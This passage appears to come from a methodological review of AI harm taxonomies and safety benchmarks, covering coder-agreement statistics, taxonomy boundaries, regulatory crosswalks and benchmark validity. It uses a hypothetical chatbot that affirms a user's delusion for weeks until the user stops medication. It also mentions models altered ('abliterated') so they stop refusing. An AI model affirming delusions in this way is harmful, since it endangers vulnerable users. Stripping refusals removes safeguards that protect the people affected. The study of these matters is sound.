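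The team also checked that their categories were distinct by measuring how much the definitions overlapped in words and meaning. The overlap was low, but two definitions can use different words and still leave people unsure where a case belongs. A more direct check is to have two people categorize the same cases and see whether they agree.

### How to measure coder agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases to which both coders give the same label. It can be misleading because coders sometimes agree by chance. If each coder chooses "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, they will agree about half the time.

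Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The scale reads like that of Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the first coder says "yes" to a proportion p₁ of the cases and the second to p₂. Then

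chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

because they can agree by both saying "yes" or by both saying "no". With more than two labels, one multiplies the two coders' proportions for each label and adds up the results.

Researchers often call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch, who acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

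The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which has the same formula but estimates chance differently. If q is the average of p₁ and p₂, then for a yes-or-no question

chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q)

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) explains that this estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. Kappa's estimate, by contrast, approaches 1 when both coders give nearly every case the same label.

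The table shows how much the measures can differ. Morrin and colleagues' figures come from pairs of clinical raters reading 185 accounts of harm from chatbots. Rowe and colleagues' figures come from two researchers checking a language model's work on Reddit posts and then comparing the finished taxonomy with MIT's.

| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the person admitted to hospital? (Morrin and colleagues) | 89.2% | 0.74 | Not given |
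| Did the person have delusions? (Morrin and colleagues) | 70.8% | 0.52 | Not given |
| Did the person harm others? (Morrin and colleagues) | 93.5% | 0.27 | Not given |
| Does the taxonomy cover this MIT subdomain? (Rowe and colleagues) | 87.5% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Are the post's assigned categories right? (Rowe and colleagues) | 71.7% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Is the summary of the post complete? (Rowe and colleagues) | 93.0% | 0.19 | 0.92 |

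Morrin and colleagues' raters agreed far more often about harm to others than about delusions, but their kappa was much lower for harm to others. Rowe and colleagues' researchers agreed on 93% of the summaries, which counts as excellent agreement by AC1 but poor agreement by kappa.

### Why a rare category can have a low kappa

After a third rater settled the disagreements, only five of the 185 accounts were labelled as describing harm to others. The first two raters had agreed on 93.5% of the accounts, which means they chose the same label for 173 and different labels for 12. Morrin and colleagues used four labels (present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned and explicitly absent), but an invented table with only two labels and the same number of disagreements shows what happens when a label is this rare.

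| | Rater B: harm to others | Rater B: no harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harm to others** | 3 | 6 |
| **Rater A: no harm to others** | 6 | 170 |

Each rater finds harm to others in nine accounts, or 4.9%. Two people who picked nine accounts at random would still agree about most of the rest:

chance agreement = 0.049 × 0.049 + 0.951 × 0.951 = 0.907

kappa = (0.935 − 0.907) / (1 − 0.907) = 0.30

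This is close to the 0.27 that Morrin and colleagues report. If each rater had found harm to others in half the accounts, chance agreement would have been only 0.5, and the same 12 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.87.

AC1 hardly penalises the rare category. Its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.049 × 0.951, or 0.093, so the same table gives

AC1 = (0.935 − 0.093) / (1 − 0.093) = 0.93

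Both calculations are correct. AC1 is high because the raters agree about the 170 accounts in which neither sees any harm to others, while kappa is low because they agree on only three of the 15 accounts in which at least one of them does. The AC1 is reassuring if the aim is to know whether the codebook works for most accounts, but kappa is more useful for someone who wants to find the cases of violence, and the table would tell them even more.

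Researchers therefore can't fix a low kappa by reporting AC1 instead. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing one with the other changes the underlying model of chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that the two values aren't comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels don't apply to AC1. Their label "substantial" therefore doesn't apply to Rowe and colleagues' AC1 of 0.645.

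That figure comes from a check of 60 posts, in which each researcher judged whether all, some or none of the model's categories were right. They agreed on 43. The published figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 59% under kappa and about 20% under AC1. In an appendix, Rowe and colleagues describe agreement as strong at every stage, but in the main text they call these scores "modest", which is more accurate. They attribute the modest scores to vague posts and fluid boundaries between harms.

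### What this means for comparing two taxonomies

Suppose two organisations publish the same taxonomy, word for word, under different titles. One person sorts 60 posts with the first, and another sorts them with the second. If two people using a single copy would agree on 72% of the posts, these two should also agree on about 72%. A critic who didn't know the taxonomies were identical might conclude that they classify more than a quarter of the posts differently.

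The measured match between two taxonomies therefore can't be expected to exceed the agreement between coders using the same taxonomy. If those coders agree on 72% of 60 posts, a 68% match between taxonomies would be only two or three posts lower, which could easily be chance. A 40% match would be good evidence that the category boundaries differ. Anything in between would be hard to interpret without many more cases.

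The true ceiling for the Reddit taxonomy may be lower, because the two researchers judged categories that the model had already chosen. Accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than independently picking the same categories from a list of 59. A similar caution applies to Rao and colleagues' review of how GPT-4o sorted their catalogue. They judged less than 1% of the sorting to be wrong, but GPT-4o had matched the MIT reviewers' independent labels only 83% of the time.

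Emphasis is especially hard to compare for rare harms. In the invented table, both raters find harm to others in 4.9% of accounts. If they had been using different taxonomies, the identical percentages would look like perfect agreement on emphasis, even though each rater did not count two-thirds of the cases the other did. A few sorting errors can also make up most of a small category. If GPT-4o had wrongly moved one in 100 of the developers' bias and failure risks into human-computer interaction, this would have added 0.8 percentage points to that category, more than the 0.6% that Rao and colleagues reported for all of it.

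Li and colleagues discussed their disagreements, and Morrin and colleagues used a third rater. Both methods probably improve the final labels, but neither removes the ceiling, because another team could discuss the same cases just as carefully and settle on different labels.

Using language models as coders can make the labels more consistent. Allmendinger and colleagues had two Claude models classify the same sample of incidents, and the models' kappa for risk type was 0.88 to 0.90, far higher than most of the human figures above. Two models from one company may share mistakes, although the main model also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents (0.92 across all labels). Even perfect consistency would show only that coders can apply the categories, because a taxonomy that put nearly everything under "system failures" would also be easy to apply consistently.

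In Rao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o assigned the same risks and incidents a category from both the MIT and DeepMind schemes. A table crossing the two sets of labels would show which cases grouped together under one scheme are separated under the other. A proper comparison of boundaries would also need two people to sort a sample independently with each scheme. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a case had moved because the boundary was different or because the coder was unsure.

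## How discipline and purpose move category boundaries

Two taxonomies can classify the same case differently because their builders had different purposes. An engineer fixing a fault needs to know where it arose, while a regulator needs to know who had a duty to prevent it. If a chatbot reveals a patient's medical record, the engineer may group the leak with other training-data problems, and the regulator may group it with other breaches of duty by hospitals.

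### What people in different fields sort by

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is an engineers' list. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sorting risks by whether they originate in training data, inference (running a trained model), output, non-technical sources, or agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf. These categories only partly follow the stages of a system's life, although others describe the atlas that way. Training, inference and output happen in sequence, but "agentic" is a kind of system, and "non-technical" collects risks that have no place in the sequence.

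Sorting by origin groups problems that one team can fix. A hiring tool that learned to reject women and a model that recites private emails could both count as training-data problems, although an employment lawyer would have no reason to group them. Security specialists divide cases differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* assigns each incident one or more mechanisms from a list by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and marks incidents that fall outside the list. Two agents that each deleted a customer's files could therefore fall into different categories if an attacker had tricked one and the other had misused a tool.

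HARM66+, the 66-type scheme in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, makes the most use of ethical theory, but it sorts harms by who or what suffers rather than by the moral principle they violate. Six of its 11 categories cover harm to individuals, and five cover harm to nature, technology, infrastructure, the economy and society. It splits harms to employment, which an economist might keep together, by putting "Job Loss and Economic Insecurity" among harms to individuals and "Workforce and Employment Harm" under "Economic and Corporate Harm".

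After building its categories, HARM66+ checked them against 11 ethical theories, scoring how directly each theory condemns each category, with 3 for direct condemnation. Physical or medical harm averaged 2.91, and digital and technological harm averaged 1.64. HARM66+ reports a strong consensus for nine categories and a moderate one for the other two. However, its statistical test only checks whether each average is above zero, and no theory scored zero for any category, so every category was bound to pass. Even a real consensus would show only that each category contains things that are wrong. Utilitarians and Kantians could agree that fraud and job loss are both bad without agreeing that they belong in separate categories.

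*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* comes from an auditing firm. Its ten main categories are mostly familiar topics, such as "Privacy and Confidentiality" and "Environmental Impact". The needs of auditors are clearer at a lower level, where Eticas divides each risk by the mechanisms that produce it, because each mechanism needs its own test. For example, it divides leaks of personal data into three mechanisms:

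- **Disclosure:** the model reveals data that someone entered while using it.
- **Memorization:** the model repeats data from its training.
- **Cross-customer contamination:** data passes between customers of a shared system.

Eticas also judges these mechanisms by different standards. On its severity scale, memorization gets the worst rating at a leak rate of 30%, but disclosure gets it only at 60%. Eticas reasons that people who type in their own data have some awareness of the exposure. In a general privacy category, both would count as the same kind of leak.

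Eticas has no test yet for cross-customer contamination, but keeps the mechanism in its taxonomy as a visible gap. At least in this case, then, auditors use tests to decide how finely to divide a risk, but don't sort only by what they can test.

### Matches that fail silently

Laws and standards divide the subject by what someone has to do and who has to do it. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compared three widely used documents:

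| Document | What it is | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A binding law | AI systems, sorted into risk tiers by intended purpose, and the firms that provide, deploy, import or distribute them |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance from the US standards agency | The work of managing risk throughout a system's life |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A voluntary international standard with certification | An organisation's policies and processes for managing AI |

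A company that follows all three often relies on a crosswalk to match their requirements. Dhiman argues that most crosswalks are built with too little attention to what determines whether a match is sound or "silently fails".

Suppose a bank has an ISO certificate that covers its policies on training data. A crosswalk matches those policies to Article 10 of the AI Act, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Both concern data management, but the certificate shows only that the bank has a suitable process. Once the rules apply in December 2027, the Act will require suitable data for each credit-scoring model. The crosswalk would still show a match even if nobody had checked the data for a new model.

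Better wording would not solve this, because the documents have different legal force and govern different things. They also assess risk differently. Credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act because the Act lists it, even if a bank that follows the NIST framework measures very little remaining risk. Dhiman recommends recording each framework's result separately, so that a low risk measurement doesn't override a legal duty.

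Dhiman bases the argument on a reading of the documents and doesn't count the failed matches in any published crosswalk, so it shows how a silent failure can happen but not how often. Dhiman's own table of eight shared areas, such as human oversight, also has an entry for every document in every row. Its users could make the same mistake if they ignored the advice about separate verdicts.

Eticas is more optimistic about matching. It links leaks of personal data to seven outside frameworks and argues that, "at the conceptual level", a single mapping lets the same evidence count towards all seven. But it also grades each match, as exact for IBM's atlas and the MIT repository, close for NIST's guidance on generative AI, and narrow for the EU AI Act. These grades are a useful precaution because "narrow" gives a compliance officer a reason to read the law before relying on the match.

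### One case in five schemes

Suppose a chatbot spends several weeks affirming a user's delusion that the neighbours are poisoning the water, and the user stops taking prescribed medication. The table places this case in five schemes, counting the two MIT taxonomies as one. Names in quotation marks come from the schemes themselves.

| Scheme | Most likely placement | What the coder has to judge |
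|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, domains | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | Whether the reliance matters more than the content, which could go under "False or misleading information" |
| MIT repository, causes | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Whether the chatbot or the user caused the risk |
| CSET framework | "Harm issue", becoming a "harm event" if the user falls ill | Whether the harm can be directly linked to the chatbot |
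| Li and colleagues' failure modes | "Hallucination", "Failure of safety guardrails", or both | Whether the chatbot stated the delusion as fact, and whether it had a relevant safety feature |
| Moore and colleagues' transcript codes | The user expresses a delusion and the chatbot endorses it | Which messages go beyond sympathy |
| Reddit taxonomy | "Severe Mental Health Crises and Self-Harm Facilitation" | Whether "AI Addiction, Dependency, and Over-reliance" also applies |

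All of these placements are defensible, but some leave out an important part of the case. None of the 28 codes that Moore and colleagues used covers stopping medication, so a coder would record weeks of delusional conversation but not the decision that put the user in danger. CSET's scheme for the AI Incident Database does not record psychological harm. Its annotators could record the danger to the user's health, but not the distress of believing that the neighbours are poisoners.

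CSET's annotators record tangible harm only if there is observable injury, loss or damage, and stopping medication is not itself an injury. If the user then relapsed and had a psychotic episode, one annotator might record harm to physical health and another might regard the episode as psychological and leave it out.

The MIT reviewers have to choose a single subdomain, but the crosswalk by Rowe and colleagues matches their category for severe mental health crises to two, "Overreliance and unsafe use" and "Exposure to toxic content". Someone following the crosswalk could file the case under toxic content, although few people would describe weeks of gentle agreement that way.

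The case fits Li and colleagues' failure modes least well, since none of the 14 describes a chatbot that agrees too readily. "Hallucination" fits if the chatbot said the neighbours were poisoning the water, but not if it only praised the user's instincts. "Failure of safety guardrails" applies only if the chatbot had a safety feature that failed. A coder might also consider "Improper use", in which someone uses AI for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards, and doesn't check the output properly. But this user may never have asked for medical advice.

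Li and colleagues' coders could at least record several failures, but Jiao and colleagues' coders can record only the one that contributed most directly. If the user were a teenager, they would have to choose between the chatbot's false claims and its missing safeguards, and the final count would not show that both had contributed.

The Reddit category fits the case best. Its definition, which mentions severe delusions and "unmonitored emotional validation", almost describes the case. The close fit is unsurprising because a language model wrote the definition from posts in which people described such experiences.

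A company could respond to these gaps by monitoring only what it can observe. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can't monitor psychological harm directly, because it may build up over many conversations and depends heavily on the user's circumstances. They built classifiers that detect eight risky chatbot behaviours in single replies, and propose combining the results over time, which could reveal the weeks of affirmation. But the classifiers process only the chatbot's replies, so they could miss it if the user wrote that they had stopped taking the medication.

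### Measuring boundary agreement with 100 cases

Matching taxonomies by their headings would miss most of these differences. In a hypothetical example, a product team and a regulator sort the same 100 chatbot complaints under the same four headings, but the product team sorts by what went wrong and the regulator by the worst result.

| Product team (rows) / Regulator (columns) | False information | Privacy | Mental health | Fraud | Total |
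|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False information** | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| **Privacy** | 1 | 14 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| **Mental health** | 3 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 20 |
| **Fraud** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| **Total** | 24 | 21 | 30 | 25 | 100 |

Every heading has a match, so a crosswalk would show perfect agreement. But the product team and the regulator put only 55 of the 100 complaints under the same heading (18 + 14 + 14 + 9). Kappa, which corrects for chance, is lower:

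chance agreement = 0.40 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.246

kappa = (0.55 − 0.246) / (1 − 0.246) = 0.40

The other 45 complaints show where the boundaries differ. The largest group is 12 complaints that the product team files under false information and the regulator files under mental health. The complaint about the chatbot that affirmed a delusion could be one of them. The product team files another seven under privacy, while the regulator files them under fraud, perhaps because a thief used the leaked details.

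Both figures depend on the names of the headings. If the regulator had swapped the labels "privacy" and "fraud", measured agreement would have fallen even though every complaint stayed in the same group. Comparing pairs of complaints avoids this problem because it measures whether the product team and the regulator group the same complaints together. The product team's 40 complaints about false information form 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2), and its four groups contain 1,375 pairs in total. The regulator also keeps 498 of those 1,375 pairs together, or 36%. If it had distributed the complaints at random among groups of the same sizes, it would have kept about 25% together.

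How many of the 45 mismatches come from different boundaries again depends on how often colleagues using the same categories agree.

### Two taxonomies on one incident database

Paeth and colleagues could almost have published a real table of this kind. They studied more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database and two taxonomies that researchers had applied to some of them, CSET's and Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). GMF records what a system was for, which technology it used and the technical reasons it failed. At most 188 incidents could have labels from both taxonomies, but they don't report how many did or show how the two sets of labels relate.

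Paeth and colleagues used difficult cases to identify four ambiguities that make incidents hard for anyone to record or classify. Three of the five researchers had helped build one of the taxonomies, so they knew these difficulties well, but the study has no outside test of how widespread the difficulties are.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Disinformation campaigns, for example, can continue for years and change as they spread. The editors gave a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own entry because it had enough reporting, but recorded other Russian campaigns as single long-running incidents. In the delusion case, an editor could date the incident from the first affirming message, the first missed dose or a later hospital admission.

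One system can harm many people in almost the same way. News reports and official investigations sometimes combine several crashes involving the same car model without enough detail to tell them apart. The database's editors have proposed recording near-identical events as "variants" of a known incident, but Sidhu and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count once or many times.

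**Harm to society.** An effect may be spread over thousands of people without visibly harming any one of them. YouTube's reported promotion of election-fraud videos is one example.

Outsiders often don't know how a system worked or how many people it affected. Sometimes nobody can find out, because the records are poor or were destroyed. It is also often impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. For example, the user in the delusion case might have stopped taking the medication anyway.

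CSET's annotators find it hard to tell whether an intangible harm has occurred or only could have. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators classify every incident independently and others review the results. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. By contrast, GMF annotators mark each technical cause as known or potential, so later editors can revise it when better evidence appears.

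A case that is easy to classify in one taxonomy may also have no place in the other. A deepfake video that humiliates someone plausibly counts as a harm under CSET's framework. But the software that made it may have worked as intended, in which case GMF annotators have no technical failure to record. A table comparing the two taxonomies would need a "not applicable" column for cases like this, where they don't conflict but only one applies.

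Ambiguous records can also make two taxonomies seem to have different boundaries when they don't. If one coder treats a chatbot's first message as the incident and another treats the hospital admission as the incident, they may choose different categories from the same list. Anyone comparing two taxonomies should therefore first give the coders an agreed description of each case, including when it began and who was affected.

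### Separating discipline from purpose and method

Purpose is a simpler explanation than professional training for many of these differences. Li and colleagues developed a taxonomy of harms and a taxonomy of failure modes from the same 499 incidents. The same people, with the same training, built both and used much of the same coding procedure. The categories differed because one taxonomy was for describing what happened to people and the other for describing what went wrong. A change of purpose can therefore move category boundaries even if little else changes.

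*RealHarm* (2025), a taxonomy of harm from conversational AI, is a weaker example of purpose shaping categories. It reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, kept 136 examples, and derived ten hazard categories from the viewpoint of companies that deploy chatbots. CSET's annotators had used the same database to help policymakers track harm. The two taxonomies have different audiences, but they also used different cases and methods, so their differences can't all be attributed to purpose.

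The evidence for a separate effect of discipline is much less clear. Auditors need tests and lawyers need to allocate duties, so their training and their purpose usually lead to the same categories. MLCommons, whose members have many backgrounds, also kept largely to hazards that people could test with prompts. This suggests that writing tests affects the categories whether or not the test writers are auditors.

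The labels "engineer", "lawyer" and "ethicist" also describe some of the builders poorly. Two researchers wrote HARM66+ for a computing conference, and Dhiman, who compared the laws and standards, is a technical program manager. Moore and colleagues' team included a psychiatrist, a psychologist, computer scientists, an education researcher and policy researchers, so their codebook did not come from a single field.

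Timing may explain other differences. Li and colleagues published their failure modes in May 2025, before the wave of lawsuits over chatbot delusions later that year, while the Reddit posts run until June 2026. Li and colleagues may therefore have left out excessive agreement because few such incidents had been reported, rather than because their training led them to overlook it.

Professional training probably influences category boundaries somewhat, because people tend to use concepts they already know. Moore and colleagues consulted psychiatric rating scales, and the Agent Incident Registry used a list from computer security. But none of these comparisons changes the builders' field while keeping their purpose, method and material the same, so they can't show how large that influence is.

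An experiment could separate the effects of discipline and purpose. Researchers could recruit several teams each of engineers, lawyers and ethicists, and ask every team to build a taxonomy from the same 200 incidents, with the same instructions and for the same purpose, such as deciding which incidents a company must report. Other people would then use each taxonomy to sort a new set of cases. If discipline affects the boundaries, taxonomies from different fields should match less well than those from the same field. New teams could repeat the exercise for a second purpose, such as deciding who should pay compensation, to show whether purpose or discipline makes the larger difference.

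## Whether safety benchmarks with the same category names measure the same thing

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Many benchmarks sort their prompts into harm categories, and several use the same names, such as privacy and fraud. Two privacy scores may still measure different things, because builders have to make several more choices to turn a category into a score. A developer who sees both scores will probably assume that they measure the same thing.

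### From a category to a score

Benchmark builders first define the category, usually in a sentence or two. They write or collect prompts that belong in it, then choose a judge, usually a language model because there can be thousands of responses to assess. Finally, they set a threshold for counting a response as unsafe.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested how much labels depend on the definition of a category. They had GPT-5.4 label the same 392 conversations using six definitions of each category, four of them from published taxonomies, including the MLCommons one. They then compared the resulting sets of labels with each other and with human labels. For non-violent crime, the disagreement between any two sets ranged from 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations. The category name can cover anything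 from copyright infringement to drug manufacture, and a short definition doesn't settle which of these count.

For hate speech, the sources disagreed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to the tighter definition of hate speech, but the conversations came from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark with no hate speech category. Few of them can have contained hate speech, and almost any two definitions will agree about conversations that contain none. HarmBench names seven other categories, but its published materials give no written criteria for what belongs in each.

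Judges also disagree about the same responses. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of three automated judges. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), most pairs of four automated classifiers had kappas below 0.20. Some of these differences may cancel out in a model's overall score, since the judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* generally produced the same trends over many responses. For someone choosing a model, it matters more whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order.

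### Campbell and Fiske's test

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score reflects both the trait and the way of measuring it. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria for the resulting correlations:

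1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

The first criterion tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. Personality tests often failed the third. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with the child's courtesy score on a word-association test. A likely reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every rating.

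For safety benchmarks, each harm category can serve as a trait and each benchmark as a method. In an invented example, two benchmarks rank five models on fraud and privacy, where 1 is the least safe.

| Model | Fraud, benchmark 1 | Fraud, benchmark 2 | Privacy, benchmark 1 | Privacy, benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
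| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The two fraud rankings differ by one place for models A and B, so their correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9. The two privacy rankings correlate at only 0.3. The fraud and privacy rankings correlate at 0.8 within benchmark 1 and 0.9 within benchmark 2, an average of 0.85.

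Fraud narrowly passes the third criterion (0.9 against 0.85), but privacy fails it badly (0.3 against 0.85). A model's fraud rank on benchmark 2 predicts its privacy rank on that benchmark better than its privacy rank on the other benchmark does.

A failure can have more than one explanation. Fraud and privacy scores could correlate strongly within a benchmark because one judge scored both, or because models that refuse to help with fraud really do tend to protect privacy. The weak correlation between the two privacy rankings is a clearer warning because it doesn't depend on how fraud and privacy are related.

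### Five benchmarks with one another's judges

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applied this test to five benchmarks. The benchmarks score responses very differently, even though all five base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI providers.

| Benchmark | Judge model | What makes a response unsafe | Average score with its own prompts and judge |
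|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | It raises an ethical concern | 0.57 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | It complies in breach of policy (4 or more on a scale of 1 to 5) | 2.5 out of 5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | It contains specific harmful details | 0.20 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | It answers, specifically and convincingly | 0.21 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It gives some level of answer | 0.97 |

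Suppose someone asks how surveillance cameras could be used to obtain private information, and a model explains the general idea without giving instructions. JailbreakBench's judge would probably label the response safe because it lacks specific details, while ForbiddenQuestions' judge would probably label it unsafe because the model answered the question.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell split each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer (the judge with its instructions, scale and threshold). They used every scorer on every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard ones, three "abliterated" ones modified to stop them refusing requests, and six that had been trained further, some for fields such as finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers assessed the same answer.

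The choice of scorer could change the results a lot. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer classed 97% of the responses to its prompts as unsafe. For the same responses, the other scorers' figures ranged from 12% (JailbreakBench) to 45% (StrongREJECT).

The choice of prompts also affected the results, but apparently less than the choice of scorer. The share of unsafe responses had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the scorer and kept the prompts, and 0.099 when they changed the prompts and kept the scorer. They call the comparison suggestive. The scorer made the larger difference for eight of the 13 models, which is weak evidence of a general rule.

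How builders chose prompts also affected how much the scorers disagreed. The scorers disagreed most (0.197) about responses to prompts from HarmEval, whose builders had used a toxicity filter to select highly toxic prompts. The scorers disagreed least (0.107) about responses to prompts from StrongREJECT, whose builders had looked for questions with specific answers that people could check.

Model rankings were stable at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination of prompts and scorer used for the rankings, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model moved across a range of nine places, so the choice of prompts or scorer could change which of two closely ranked models looked safer. The rankings use four scorers and leave out ForbiddenQuestions' scorer, which classed nearly every response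 as unsafe and so barely separated the models.

### Which categories agree

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared model rankings on the ten categories that appeared in more than one benchmark. The first column of figures shows how closely the rankings for a category matched across benchmarks. The second shows how closely they matched the rankings for other categories in the same benchmark.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
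|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
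| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Four categories pass the third criterion, but only narrowly. With 13 models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes its correlation with another by at least 0.005, so margins of 0.003 and 0.006 mean very little. Fraud passes by the same amount as financial advice fails. The two figures nearly match for the first seven categories and are far apart for the last three, and this difference is therefore more informative than which categories pass.

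The high correlations in both columns may partly reflect the choice of models, because a set that includes models modified to stop refusing will produce similar rankings for almost any kind of harmful request. The low agreement on privacy is more striking given how different the models were.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the gap to the difference between concrete and contextual categories. Helping someone commit fraud or write malware is a fairly specific act, so benchmark builders can more easily agree on what counts as unsafe. Whether a response about privacy or politics is harmful depends more on the circumstances. When they read the prompts that most divided the scorers, they found that many fell between discussion and assistance. Some asked how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent. Others led the model to refuse but then explain the subject,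 which a scorer looking for any ethical concern could still class as unsafe.

This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks may also have tested different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, and Slattery and colleagues had already complained that authors use "privacy" for both leaked training data and government surveillance. The category of hate, harassment and violence is also broad, and each benchmark could include its parts in different proportions. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing how different scorers rank the models on one benchmark's privacy prompts. If those rankings agreed, differences between the benchmarks' prompts would be the more likely cause.

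Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the category analysis as exploratory. Their four standard models have seven to nine billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies sell. The study can't show which part of a scorer matters most, because each scorer combines a judge model with its own instructions and threshold.

### The effect of the answer format

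A larger study suggests that the problem isn't limited to these five benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks with unreliable or nearly uniform scores, and grouped the rest by what their builders said they measured. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, generally ranked models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety property (refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content) often didn't. Some pairs of these safety benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

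The answer format partly explained which benchmarks agreed. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple-choice questions, free answers checked against a key, or free answers scored by a language model. Two benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models similarly, and sharing a format had about twice as strong an effect as measuring the same concept. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the free-answer refusal benchmarks.

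They found a similar pattern for gender and racial bias. A benchmark's gender score agreed better with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score. Campbell and Fiske's third criterion is meant to detect this failure.

Some bias benchmarks may be measuring reasoning ability instead of bias. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

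Bias can take several forms, so two benchmarks could each measure a different form well and still rank models differently. In that case, it would be a mistake to treat their scores as interchangeable because they share a name. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

The studies so far compare scores, but researchers can also compare the prompts directly to see what each benchmark covers. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, combined prompts from five benchmarks, including MLCommons's AILuminate. They converted each prompt into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and grouped them with k-means, the algorithm that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had used on chatbot replies.

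They chose six groups, partly by using the silhouette score, which measures how well a point fits its own group:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here *a* is a prompt's average distance from the others in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. The average silhouette was about 0.47, so a typical prompt was roughly half as far from the others in its group as from those in the nearest other group. The groups were fairly distinct but far from perfectly separate. A second method for choosing the number of groups suggested five.

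The benchmarks' prompts were spread unevenly across subjects, with GretelAI's concentrated in privacy and WildGuardMix's in self-harm. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark largely because it handles the subject that dominates it well.

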